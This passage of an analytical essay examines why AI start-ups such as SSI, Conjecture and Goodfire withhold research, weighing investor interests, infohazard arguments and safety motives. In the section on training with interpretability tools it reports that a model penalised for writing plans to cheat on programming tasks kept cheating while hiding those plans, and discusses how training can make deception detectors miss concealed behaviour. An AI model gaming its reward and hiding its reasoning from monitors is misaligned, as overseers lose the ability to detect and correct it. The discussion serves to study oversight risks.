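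SSI's investors may have wanted a product, but that doesn't mean they wanted research papers. A product would bring in revenue and show buyers of SSI's shares what the company can do, while most of the method could stay secret. Publishing the method would do much less for the share price and would help competitors more. Investors could therefore press SSI to launch a model and still be glad that it publishes nothing about how the model works.

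In August 2026, FutureSearch put the chance that SSI would release or announce anything that year at 8%. It gave a 42% chance that nothing would be public by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance that the first thing to appear would be a research publication or a demonstration. Its median forecast for SSI's valuation at the end of 2027 was still $32 billion, so it did not expect continued silence to lower it. These are one forecaster's estimates, and valuations of companies without revenue are hard to predict.

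SSI's investors also have different interests. Sequoia profits only if its SSI shares gain value. Alphabet owns Google, which could use anything SSI published in its own models, so Alphabet might gain from publication as a competitor even while losing as a shareholder. Globes noted that if models could keep learning from what they read, large developers might need fewer processors. Publishing such a method could hurt Nvidia's sales, while publishing one that made larger computers more useful would help them. Nvidia and SSI did not disclose the financial terms of their deal, as eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) noted, so outsiders cannot tell whether it limits what SSI may publish.

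### Conjecture's backers

Conjecture's known investors were mostly wealthy people from the technology industry. Nat Friedman had run the code-sharing site GitHub, the Collison brothers had founded the payments company Stripe, and Andrej Karpathy had been a researcher at OpenAI. Another investor, Sam Bankman-Fried, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a major donor to AI safety work in 2022. Some may have cared about Conjecture's mission as well as its profits, but their reasons for investing are not on record. The price they paid, the size of each stake, and any right they had to see unpublished work are not on record either.

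The main known term is that the founders controlled the company, so investors could neither impose non-disclosure by default nor end it. They could still have influenced the company by refusing to fund it again, which is often a minority investor's strongest power.

Conjecture's secrecy rule could have suited even investors who cared only about profit, because the faster training methods it covered were also potential trade secrets. The company also tried to earn money from products that did not require it to reveal those methods, including Verbalize, a transcription tool it offered in 2023.

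There is no public evidence that an investor in Conjecture, Goodfire or SSI ever asked the company to keep research secret. Investment contracts and board discussions are private, though, so some may have. Investors may also have had no need to ask, since founders choose their investors and anyone who disliked a company's approach to publishing could decline to invest.

### How many neolabs publish code

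*The Economist* counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised a combined $23 billion, according to Singh. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and slightly more than half had published code.

These figures show that some companies with nothing to sell also give code away. Of the 29 companies, at most 10 (less than 35%) had a product and at least 15 (slightly more than half) had published code, so at least five had published code without having a product. They may have wanted to attract recruits or investors, or to prepare the market for a later product. SSI's silence is therefore not typical of young AI companies that have nothing to sell yet.

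The count is weak evidence of how open these companies are, since a short demonstration is enough to qualify. It also has no comparison group of nonprofit institutes or university laboratories, so it can't show whether raising money from investors makes a research group more secretive.

The total also depends on what counts as a neolab. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* gives more than 40 companies and $40 billion over three years. Goodfire describes itself as a neolab, but Conjecture, founded in 2022, is probably too old for *The Economist*'s count.

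A count of companies also doesn't show how unevenly the money is spread. If the $8 billion that *The Economist* gives for SSI is all part of the $23 billion, about 35% of the money went to one company that has published no code.

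## Is it dangerous to publish alignment research?

A company can profit from secrecy and still be right that publishing its work would be dangerous. Conjecture said it kept its research private by default because publishing it could be dangerous. In 2023 researchers debated this danger at length on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They focused mostly on mechanistic interpretability, which Conjecture's early staff worked on and Goodfire works on now.

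### The case for withholding

The argument has three steps:

1. Research that makes AI safer can also help people build more powerful AI.
2. If powerful AI arrives sooner, people have less time to learn how to control it.
3. Nobody can undo a publication.

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) describes several ways interpretability could make AI more powerful. A researcher who studies how a network works might discover how to improve it. The finding might also inspire someone else to design a better network, or lead to tools that shorten each round of trial and error. For example, a developer teaching a model chemistry could look inside it to see whether it had learned a particular concept, and change the training straight away if it had not.

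Hobbhahn and Chan thought that the more interpretability helped alignment, the more it would probably help capabilities, because both depend on understanding networks. A researcher who signed his comments on their draft as Lucius thought alignment would require people to understand language models well enough to write by hand, without training, a model about as good as GPT-2. Developers found today's designs mostly by guesswork, so he expected anyone with that understanding to be able to improve on them enormously.

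In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined how openness could leave less time for safety work. He expected more openness across AI to speed up other research more than safety research, because safety researchers already share most of their work. He thought this effect was fairly small and worried more about competition. If all developers have the same algorithms, they will probably be close together when one of them is about to build a very powerful system. Suppose the safety controls take six months to design and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a two-year lead could wait, but one with rivals a month behind would lose its lead to someone less careful. The same problem arises if the controls make the system much slower.

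The third step matters most for major results. Hobbhahn and Chan pointed out that a few findings have far more effect than all the others. A company that has published five minor results without causing harm has therefore learned little about the effects of publishing a major one.

### When several groups know the same secret

A dangerous result is harder to contain when several groups have it, because any of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this is a problem even if every group wants what is best for everyone. Each group may misjudge the danger, and the result comes out if even one of them thinks it harmless.

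Their model is simple. Let V be the true value of publishing, which is negative if publishing does harm. Each of N groups estimates V with a random error and publishes if its estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, the probability that at least one group publishes a harmful result is

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single group has a 16% chance of publishing by mistake. The chance that at least one group does so is about 50% with four groups and 82% with ten.

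Bostrom and colleagues gave real examples, though they thought it might be too early to say whether the people involved were wrong. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and they kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was dangerous. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he decided Germany might be building a bomb and told his colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

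The paper's remedy is a principle of conformity, which holds that the more people are able to act alone, the more reluctant each should be to do so. In one version of the model, a group acting alone should publish if it estimates the value of publishing to be above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two groups and to 1 for each of four. In practice, an AI company seldom knows how many others have found the same thing and decided not to publish it.

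The curse also works in reverse, when anyone can block a decision. Conjecture's procedure let any member of a secret project prevent its release. If four people judge a harmless result with a true value of +1, with the same errors as before, the chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it is again about 50%. Discussion among colleagues should reduce the number of mistakes, but the rule still favours too much secrecy.

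Some people reject the principle altogether. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, argues that unilateral action has usually been beneficial, and points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support them. The objection is fair, because many advances started with somebody who ignored the majority. But it applies best to reversible actions, and a company cannot undo the publication of a method for making AI more powerful.

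### Replies to the argument

One common reply is that somebody else will find the idea soon anyway. Nonlinear's summary of the literature recommends asking how rare the information is and how large its effect could be. If an idea could have large effects but many people are about to discover it, the summary suggests trying to control how people use it, since it will be hard to keep secret. Interpretability researchers often reach similar results at about the same time. For example, Arora and colleagues published on the neuron basis a few months before Nick Cammarata. But a delay can still be useful. The summary also includes advice to usually put off wide disclosure for as long as possible, unless you know somebody else is about to publish.

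Another reply is that safety researchers gain more from publication than developers do. Few people work on interpretability and many work on making AI more powerful. One reader of Hobbhahn and Chan argued that each published result therefore speeds up the smaller field by a larger proportion. A reader of *Interpretability externalities case study*, a later LessWrong post on the same subject, thought instead that the larger group would make more use of any result, especially since alignment is the harder problem.

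A third commenter explained why the imbalance does not settle whether publishing is dangerous. One more way to improve models may add little if developers already have many, while a single workable method could help alignment researchers a great deal if they have almost none. This is a good argument for publishing most results, since developers can usually improve their models by making them larger, but a weaker one for publishing a discovery that changes how people build networks.

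Large developers may also know the idea already, since they have big research teams and do not publish everything. In that case, publishing it helps outside researchers without giving the leading developers new information. It could still help smaller competitors catch up, which was Bostrom's main worry.

The most persuasive reply is that safety research needs outside critics more than other AI research does. Bostrom pointed out that developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about what it can do, because they get much more objective feedback on its abilities. They can check whether a model solves a mathematics problem, but a method for detecting deception may seem to work until a model deceives in a new way. Secrecy also keeps bad ideas from being criticized, as Beren found when people told him about supposedly dangerous discoveries that researchers had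 published years before.

Some researchers thought the question had received too much attention. Neel Nanda, in a comment that Hobbhahn and Chan published with their post, wrote that research that would be harmful to publish is mostly not worth doing. He wanted a large, open field and thought beginners worried far too much. Stephen Casper, another alignment researcher, also thought it was often better to avoid work that is too risky to publish. If somebody had to do it, he wanted it to be people who would not profit from the results. Companies like these three do not meet that condition, because their founders and investors own shares.

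*My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a LessWrong post, takes the most extreme position against secrecy. It argues that no group can keep a secret forever, and that nothing can be very dangerous once everyone knows how it works. It concludes that anyone who knows a dangerous secret should warn the government and then tell the world. The claim about danger is doubtful. Bostrom gives the example of a harmful microbe that is cheap to engineer and very expensive to defend against. Everyone would be less safe if everyone knew how to make it.

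Several people wanted something between secrecy and full publication. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have liked interpretability researchers to share everything with each other and promise not to use it to make AI more powerful. Hobbhahn and Chan suggested showing risky work to a few trusted people first, then perhaps posting it on a specialist forum, and only later submitting it to a conference. They warned that a forum post can still spread widely through social media. When a reader asked how a trusted group could share work across organisations, a supporter of the idea admitted that he mostly meant keeping work within one research group.

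### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company has developed a new interpretability method and has to decide whether to publish it. All the numbers here are invented.

There are 1,000 safety researchers in the world. If the company publishes, 200 of them will use the method and save three months of work each, for a benefit of 600 researcher-months. There is also a 10% chance that developers can use the method to build powerful AI three months earlier, so the expected acceleration is 0.3 months. Each month of acceleration removes 1,000 researcher-months of safety work, because all the safety researchers have one month less before powerful AI arrives.

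The company should publish if

B > a × h,

where B is the benefit, a is the expected acceleration in months, and h is the harm per month. The harm is 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 researcher-months, which is less than 600, so the company should publish. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Benefit | Harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 300 | Publish |
| Developers have a 25% chance of using the method | 600 | 750 | Withhold |
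| There is also a 2% chance of a breakthrough that brings powerful AI forward by two years | 600 | 780 | Withhold |
| Each lost month does three times as much harm | 600 | 900 | Withhold |
| Another group will soon publish the method, which halves both figures | 300 | 150 | Publish |
| There is an 80% chance that developers already know the method | 600 | 60 | Publish |

If another group is about to publish the method, the company's decision matters less, but the right choice stays the same. The argument that others will soon find the idea therefore favours publishing only if their discovery would reduce the harm of publishing more than the benefit. The chance that developers already know the method does favour publishing, because it reduces the harm but not the benefit.

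The strongest reason for caution about publishing general ideas is that even a small chance of a capabilities breakthrough can reverse the decision to publish, and a company can hardly estimate that chance. But breakthroughs can also help safety. If the same method had a 2% chance of saving all 1,000 researchers a year of work, the expected benefit of publishing it would rise by 240 researcher-months.

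The harm per month is even harder to estimate. If researchers can only develop some controls once a powerful system is nearly finished, as Bostrom thought possible, the last few months before its release may be worth much more than earlier ones. He also recognised that the harm could be smaller because almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, and if powerful AI could cure diseases, releasing it sooner would save people alive today. Two people could therefore agree on how far a paper would speed up AI and still disagree about whether to publish it, because one of them cares more about future generations.

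In a passage that a commenter quoted in reply to Hobbhahn and Chan, the writer 1a3orn said he would accept AI capabilities arriving six months earlier if, in five years, everyone could easily look inside their models. Assuming for illustration that every month of safety work has equal value, researchers would have 54 months with tools for doing this instead of 60 without them. The tools would make up for the lost time if they made researchers about 11% more productive, which good tools could plausibly do.

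### Has interpretability made models more capable?

The best-known case began with induction heads, which Anthropic's researchers found inside language models. An induction head finds an earlier use of the current word and predicts that the word that came after it then will come next again. If a story introduces Maria Lopez and later mentions Maria, an induction head makes "Lopez" more likely to come next.

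In December 2022 the designers of H3, a new kind of language model, wrote that this work had inspired them. An ordinary language model uses attention to compare every word with every other. H3 replaces most of that attention with a state space model, which passes information along a text in a running summary. According to *Interpretability externalities case study*, the computing needed for a text of n tokens grows with n² with attention and with n log n in H3. For a text of 100,000 tokens, n² is 10 billion and n log n is less than 2 million, though the difference in real programs would be much smaller. Another design, Hyena, built on H3.

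These designs show that developers use published interpretability research, but not that it improved the best models. Chan commented on the case study that, as far as he knew, no gain of this kind had lasted as models grew larger or had contributed to a leading model. He also thought H3 should not change people's minds much either way, since few attempted improvements of any kind last, and a single one that did could matter a great deal.

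Christopher Potts of Stanford University gave a longer list of successes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), a discussion paper for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic held in August 2025. In his first example, from 2013, two researchers used a new way of explaining an image classifier's decisions to find a better classifier. In another, researchers studied how language models keep track of word order and found methods that work on much longer texts. These are important improvements, but Potts counts any careful analysis of how a model behaves as interpretability. None of the examples he names depended on sparse autoencoders, the main thing Goodfire released.

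Potts was more doubtful about safety. He thought interpretability had not come close to making AI safer, and that the gains so far came mostly from testing models' behaviour, adjusting their training and designing the software around them. His example was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. OpenAI noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as Potts knew, nobody had found it by looking inside the model.

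If interpretability has done little for capabilities or safety, then publishing it has done little harm or good. That was a reasonable view in 2025, but past effects may be a poor guide to future ones. Hobbhahn and Chan had warned that interpretability might have had little effect because its tools were not yet good enough. If Cammarata is right that researchers can read most neurons in very large models, the tools are improving, and both the benefit and the harm of publishing should grow. Outsiders could easily miss the harm, because developers are unlikely to announce an interpretability finding that helped them beat a competitor.

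### Training models with interpretability tools

Goodfire wants to use interpretability to improve models. In the headline of its February 2026 funding announcement on PR Newswire, it said it had raised the money to design models with interpretability, and that year it published a paper on training a model to make up fewer facts.

In a simple version of this kind of training, a program called a detector checks the model's internal activity while it answers questions, looking for a pattern that tends to appear when the model invents something. The training rewards answers in which the pattern is weak. Ordinary training rewards only what the model writes, so a model can learn to sound convincing without being accurate. A detector might catch this.

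Potts supports the approach because he thinks the best interpretability methods tend to be ones that researchers can also use to improve models, and he wanted the field to look for more of them. Hobbhahn and Chan had earlier suggested that a more efficient model might be safer if the gain came from understanding it rather than from scale and guesswork. But they expected other developers to modify such a model by trial and error until it was hard to understand again.

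The main objection is that training can make the detector unreliable. A model can get a better score by inventing fewer facts, or by inventing just as many while its internal activity changes so that the detector misses them. The detector flags fewer inventions in both cases, so the developer can no longer tell whether the model is honest.

OpenAI reported a similar effect in 2025, though its experiment concerned a model's written reasoning, not its internal activity. When the company penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat on programming tasks, the model mostly stopped writing about its plans but kept cheating. Internal activity may be harder for training to disguise, but the result is a good reason to test the method carefully before relying on it.

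In 2023, long before Goodfire announced its plan, Nanda thought that using interpretability in training could easily improve capabilities and alignment together, and that researchers should practise it. He also worried that it might break the interpretability tools and make a model's failures harder to notice.

A company can reduce this risk by using some detectors for training and keeping others only for checking the finished model. This gives it another safety reason to withhold research, because if it publishes all its tests for deception, developers may train their models to pass those particular tests. Hobbhahn and Chan compared this to leaking a test set (the examples researchers keep out of training to measure what a model has really learned). The company could still publish how its detectors work and how well they perform.

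The risk also affects Goodfire's work at OpenAI. If OpenAI trains a model against the detectors that found a problem, it will need different detectors to check whether the problem is gone.

### Ideas, tools and weights

The danger of publishing depends on what a company releases. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom distinguished idea hazards, in which a general idea is dangerous even without details, from data hazards, in which specific data is dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. As an example of the first, a capable physicist in 1939 might have needed only the idea of a fission bomb to start working out the rest.

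General ideas about how to train or design networks carry the most risk of speeding up AI, because developers can apply them to any model. Most interpretability results are less general. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that methods for detecting what a model represents carried less risk than basic insights into how networks work, and that further examples of a known phenomenon carried very little. Drawing attention to an idea that is already public can also be risky. Bostrom called this an attention hazard, and concern about it explains the last two items on Conjecture's list. An obvious attempt to hide an idea can have the same effect, because it suggests that the idea is valuable.

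Tools also help developers, but secrecy damages tools more than it damages ideas. A program for examining networks improves as people use it, report faults and add features. 1a3orn gave the example of PyTorch, free software that many researchers use to build neural networks and that thousands of people have improved. A company could discover a good idea alone, but it would struggle to find all the faults in a tool that only its own staff used. This favours publishing most interpretability software, except for the detectors that researchers need to keep in reserve.

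Publishing the weights of a sparse autoencoder carries less risk of shortening AI timelines than either. Goodfire's larger Llama SAE describes one layer of one model, so it would be little help to a developer building a better one. The main danger is that someone might use it to make that model behave badly, which is why Goodfire filtered out some features. Publishing the weights of a complete language model is much more dangerous if the model can do serious harm, because anyone who downloads them can train away its refusals.

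Companies can also publish non-technical information. Bostrom thought that openness about goals, plans and capabilities would help outsiders prepare for advanced AI without showing them how to build it, although news of a rival's progress might make developers race harder. He was most positive about openness on safety techniques, which "seems unambiguously good" as long as it does not reveal too much else. SSI, for example, could publish its safety tests before publishing anything about how it trains models.

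Bostrom thought that openness about science and code would do less harm in the early years of AI, because most of the information would have spread anyway by the time systems became dangerous. A company could therefore start open and become secretive later. But if it keeps that option, other developers cannot rely on its promise to share, and they have less reason to cooperate with it.

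## Is research withheld for safety or for business?

Publishing alignment research is sometimes dangerous, but that doesn't explain why a particular company keeps its research private. A company could withhold a dangerous result purely for profit, or a harmless one because it mistakenly thought publishing it was dangerous.

Safety and business motives are hard to tell apart because they usually lead to the same precautions. Investors who want a company's best idea to stay exclusive, for example, would also ask for non-disclosure agreements like Conjecture's.

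A company's own explanation for withholding research doesn't help much. Safety is a more flattering reason than profit, so a company is likely to cite it either way, and outsiders cannot judge whether a result was dangerous without seeing it. Some agreements allow withholding for both kinds of reason. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from its assessor Apollo Research because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection".

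A founder who owns a fifth of a company and thinks its ideas are dangerous has both a business reason and a safety reason to withhold research, and may not know whether either would be enough alone. A more useful question is whether the company would still withhold research if one reason disappeared. Nobody can test this directly, but outsiders can look for decisions where the two motives would lead to different choices, and can compare the company with similar groups that have no investors.

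### What each motive predicts

A piece of evidence helps only if it is more likely under one motive than under another. For evidence E,

odds after seeing E = odds before × P(E | safety) / P(E | trade secrecy).

Suppose 90% of companies that withhold research for safety use non-disclosure agreements, as do 95% of those that withhold it for profit. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The likelihood ratio of safety to profit is about 0.95, so a company's use of such agreements is almost no evidence of its motive. Now suppose 60% of the safety-motivated companies would refuse to show a method to a partner who would pay for it, compared with 10% of the others. After learning of such a refusal, someone who started at even odds should think safety six times as likely as profit, a probability of about 86%.

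A company that withholds research for safety should have a written standard for which kinds of harm justify secrecy, or its staff won't know what to hold back. It should also withhold hazardous results from its customers and investors, including chipmakers and cloud providers, because they too can spread a dangerous method. And it should keep those results secret even after they lose their commercial value.

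A company that withholds research to protect trade secrets would probably be willing to share it with anyone who pays and signs a contract. It would probably also publish research that no longer gives it a competitive advantage, since papers on old methods can still attract recruits.

If the company is mainly trying to please investors, its publicity should cluster around funding rounds, when it is negotiating the price of its shares.

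None of these tests is conclusive. A written standard is easy to produce, and a cautious company might share a result under contract with a partner it trusts.

| Prediction | Conjecture | Goodfire | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: a written standard tied to a hazard | Yes, information that would hasten AGI | Partly; it filters harmful features but has no public rule for research | None public |
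| Safety: withholds from commercial partners too | Evidence missing; nobody has reported what its investors or customers saw | Yes for harmful features, no for its tools | No; Nvidia saw research before investing |
| Safety: secrecy outlasts commercial value | Probably, though perhaps nobody is left to release anything | Evidence missing | Evidence missing; outsiders don't know what it has |
| Trade secrecy: shares under contract | Evidence missing, though the policy allowed sharing with chosen groups | Yes, with customers and OpenAI | Shared with Nvidia; terms unknown |
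| Trade secrecy: releases what no longer gives an edge | Partly; it published research but hid its use of known training tricks | Partly; it released SAEs but not the old feature names | No research released; Sutskever discusses old ideas |
| Investor interest: publicity timed to fundraising | Evidence missing; the dates of any later rounds are not public | One close match, in April 2025 | Yes, but on very few occasions |

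Of the examples in the table, Goodfire's filter is the clearest evidence of a safety motive. The company removed features for malicious behaviour from its paid service but offers them to safety researchers who ask. A company guarding a trade secret would give customers access and refuse researchers.

Conjecture's secrecy about published training techniques also fits a safety motive better than a business one, but the evidence isn't decisive. Hundreds of papers claim to speed up training, and a rival would save money by learning which techniques another company had found worth using.

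Two similar Goodfire projects, on models with different owners, suggest that the client's wishes affect publication more than the hazard of the method does. In September, Ai2 (2026), a nonprofit research institute, described how Goodfire had used Ai2's open post-training stack (the tools and data for the last stages of training) to trace unwanted behaviour. The project examined preference training, which shows a model better and worse answers and can accidentally weaken a safeguard. Two months later, Goodfire agreed to look for unwanted behaviour at OpenAI, where the main audience for the work is OpenAI's own staff.

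OpenAI's models are also more capable than Ai2's, so safety could explain some of the difference. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include periods for responsible disclosure, which normally means telling the owner of a faulty system before anyone else and allowing time for a fix. That delay protects the public as well as OpenAI.

SSI accepted some exposure to a competitor even before it showed its work to Nvidia. It had developed its systems on chips in Google's cloud, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). Cloud providers do not normally read their customers' code, but a company worried above all about leaks might have avoided a rival's data centres. SSI may have had little choice, since few companies can supply that much computing power.

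### Goodfire's two announcements in April 2025

Goodfire released its sparse autoencoders for DeepSeek R1 on 15 April 2025. On 17 April it published *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* (a Series A is usually a start-up's first large funding round). The text carried by Silicon Valley Daily also used published research as a selling point, crediting Goodfire's researchers with three of the most-cited papers in mechanistic interpretability.

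How surprising is a gap of two days? Goodfire lists six open models on Hugging Face. The two Llama SAEs came out together, so the six amount to five releases, all apparently in 2025. If Goodfire had picked the five dates at random, the chance that at least one would fall within two days of 17 April is

1 − (1 − 5/365)⁵ ≈ 7%.

The same calculation for all 16 of Goodfire's research posts that year gives about 20%. The match is therefore suggestive, but the probability depends on which posts are counted, and someone looking for a suspicious date will choose the kind of post that provides one.

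There are also innocent explanations for the timing. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Goodfire trained one of its two SAEs on a mathematics dataset that Hugging Face described on 10 February. Two months is a reasonable time for such a project, so the work may have been ready only in mid-April. Goodfire may also have held the funding news until the research was ready, since moving an announcement by a week is easier than finishing research a week early. In that case, the research was not delayed.

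The investors in the round had already decided by 15 April, so a release meant to impress them would have had to come earlier. Goodfire did release the Llama SAEs earlier, 97 days before the funding announcement. But it had promised in December to release them within weeks of launching its Ember service, so the product launch explains the timing just as well.

Goodfire's other releases are not close to any known funding round. The Hugging Face page shows when each SAE was last updated, not when it was released, so the order is approximate. Goodfire last updated an SAE for an image model in May, one for the DNA model Evo 2 in June, and one for gpt-oss-20b in August, three days after OpenAI published that open language model. Goodfire labelled the gpt-oss-20b SAE a hackathon project, and none of its research titles mention it. So it did release another open SAE for a language model after R1,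 with much less publicity.

The timing test fits SSI better. The Nvidia announcement of July 2026 included a rare description of SSI's research, which Sutskever said focused on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. SSI's other main news since its launch has also been about money. But Sutskever's long interview in November 2025 did not coincide with a known funding round, and a company that announces little besides investments will pass this test almost automatically.

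### Two groups without investors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit funded by donations and grants, adopted a rule like Conjecture's more than three years earlier. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit.

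Soares worried that MIRI's attempts to understand intelligence more clearly could also help people build more powerful AI. He also thought secrecy would help his researchers think. They tended to avoid ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet considered, and they said they thought more freely at closed retreats. He also wanted them to spend their time on research rather than on explaining it. That last reason could apply to any small company with a hard problem, and it concerns neither safety nor money.

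MIRI kept publishing some theoretical work, such as Scott Garrabrant's mathematical framework for reasoning about time and causes, but kept its new research private. In December 2020 its *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that the private research had "largely failed", because neither Soares nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as the institute's main work. As far as is publicly known, MIRI has not released the details. In 2024 it prioritized policy and public communication over technical research.

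MIRI had no share price to protect, so its example shows that safety concerns alone can lead to non-disclosure by default. This makes Conjecture's stated reasons more believable, especially since Conjecture used almost the same phrase and named Yudkowsky as a possible adviser. The timing test calls for caution, though, because organisations that depend on donors also publicise their plans when they need money. MIRI announced its policy on 22 November 2018 and opened its annual fundraiser four days later.

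EleutherAI had no investors either, and it chose to share its work openly. Volunteers ran it at first on donated computing power. In 2023 it became a nonprofit institute with support from Hugging Face, Stability AI and others, as TechCrunch reported in *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit*. To help others study how models learn, Stella Biderman and colleagues that year released *Pythia*, a set of 16 language models with 154 saved stages of training for each, which is a more complete record than most companies would release.

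EleutherAI never released everything, and it has since tried to reduce hazards in ways other than withholding work. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), its researchers and the UK AI Security Institute removed text about dangerous biology from some models' training data, then released the models openly. Neither MIRI nor EleutherAI has investors, yet both gave safety reasons for opposite publication policies, so having no investors doesn't determine how open a group will be.

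Some of EleutherAI's donors sell services that benefit from open models, so a donor can have a commercial interest in openness too. Nat Friedman invested in Conjecture and also gave money to EleutherAI, so he evidently didn't insist on one approach to publishing.

### Anthropic's review of each release

Anthropic sells AI models and has raised far more from investors than any of the three companies. Its staff have said it treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI development, and sends difficult cases to a formal infohazard review. Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish its research on making models more capable.

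Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is also evidence of a safety motive, and it is harder to fake than a policy. The company had trained the first version by the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, and released it about a year later, when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. A company interested only in sales would have tried to launch first. The delay may also have had practical reasons, since Anthropic was then a small company with little experience of serving customers.

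Anthropic's publications since then still fit both motives. It has published detailed interpretability research, including its method for tracing the steps of a model's computation, but it keeps Claude's weights private. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), its study of Claude 3 Sonnet, let readers browse many of the features, but Anthropic didn't release the SAEs. They would have been of little use without access to the model, and releasing the model would have given away the product.

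The staff's short description still seems to be the latest public account of the review procedure, and outsiders do not know who conducts the review or what counts as a difficult case. In September 2026, however, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, as Mowshowitz noted when he compared the pledge with OpenAI's programme. If those evaluators are allowed to see what the review has blocked, they could check whether it did so because of hazard or commercial value, without publishing the secrets.

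### Four readings of SSI

Sutskever defended secrecy on safety grounds long before he had any shares in SSI. In January 2016, when OpenAI was a nonprofit a few weeks old, he emailed his co-founders that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI. OpenAI published the email in 2024, in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*. He feared that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. He is therefore probably sincere when he connects SSI's method to its safety. In the same email he called sharing useful for recruitment in the short term, so he was already thinking about openness as a business tool.

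Sutskever gave a different emphasis in 2023, after OpenAI withheld nearly all technical details of GPT-4. In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, he told James Vincent of *The Verge* that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change as models became more dangerous. This is unusually direct testimony about motives, and it favours trade secrecy as the explanation. He was discussing another company and an earlier model, but SSI faces the same competitors with less money, and the decision to show its research to Nvidia is consistent with protecting a valuable idea.

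Secrecy can also hide a lack of results. One critic of the November 2025 interview guessed that SSI had no great ideas beyond those of the large developers, and that its silence conveniently hid this. He pointed to Vicarious and Numenta, two ambitious AI research companies that had struggled to turn their research into products. MIRI's experience gives the guess some support, because outsiders had no way to know that its private research was failing until MIRI announced it.

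Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that if sellers can prove a product's quality at no cost, every seller with good news will speak, so buyers should assume the worst about those who stay silent. But Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) found that when disclosure is costly, sellers with fairly good news also stay silent. SSI would probably lose the most by revealing its best idea. If SSI had a 95% chance of staying silent with a breakthrough and a 98% chance without one, someone who thought a breakthrough 30% likely before the silence should still think it about 29% likely afterward.

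Nvidia's decision to invest after seeing the research is better evidence than SSI's silence, and it makes it unlikely that SSI has no results. But the investment may be less risky than it looks. If SSI spent the whole reported $5 billion on Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia kept 70 cents of each dollar after production costs, Nvidia would recover $3.5 billion, so its stake would have cost a net $1.5 billion.

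Investors' interests may also explain SSI's silence. If SSI's valuation rests on Sutskever's name, as Exame suggested, a modest but respectable paper could disappoint shareholders who paid for a breakthrough. They may prefer that SSI publish nothing until it has something spectacular, even if the research is going reasonably well. No investor has said so, and the reported pressure on SSI was for a product.

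### How far each motive explains each company

Safety best explains Conjecture's rule for withholding information. The company wrote down a standard based on hazard, applied it to information with little commercial value, and resembled a nonprofit that had no investors. The case for safety is much weaker for cognitive emulation, where trade secrecy or unfinished work would explain the missing details equally well. There is almost no evidence that investors influenced either decision.

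Trade secrecy probably explains most of what Goodfire withholds, particularly its paid platform and the software it uses to train SAEs. Safety convincingly explains a smaller part, the harmful features. Investor interest may have affected the timing of an announcement or two, but nothing suggests that it kept research from the public. Client confidentiality is likely to matter more as Goodfire works inside OpenAI. Goodfire reportedly refused OpenAI's approach because it could be worth more alone, and Mowshowitz invited readers to draw their own conclusions about its motives. That reason is commercial, but a company that wanted every developer to have good interpretability tools would also have refused.

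SSI's main reason for withholding research is most likely trade secrecy (moderate confidence), because it showed a prospective investor research that it will not show the public. Safety is probably a second reason, since Sutskever has long held that it justifies withholding research, but he hasn't explained why it would justify withholding test results as well as methods. SSI could also be silent partly because it lacks results, and investors' high expectations may reinforce that silence. Safety would seem a more important reason if SSI published a standard like Conjecture's, or if it had kept its most dangerous work from Nvidia too.

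## What does withholding cost other researchers?

Nobody can measure how useful an unpublished paper would have been to other researchers, but the history of a published one gives some idea. For example, Conjecture published early work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and Goodfire later built its first products on the same method.

### A rough report from Conjecture

In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge (who later criticised strong secrecy norms) posted Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They called it preliminary and incomplete, and said they were sharing it early so that others could start extracting features too.

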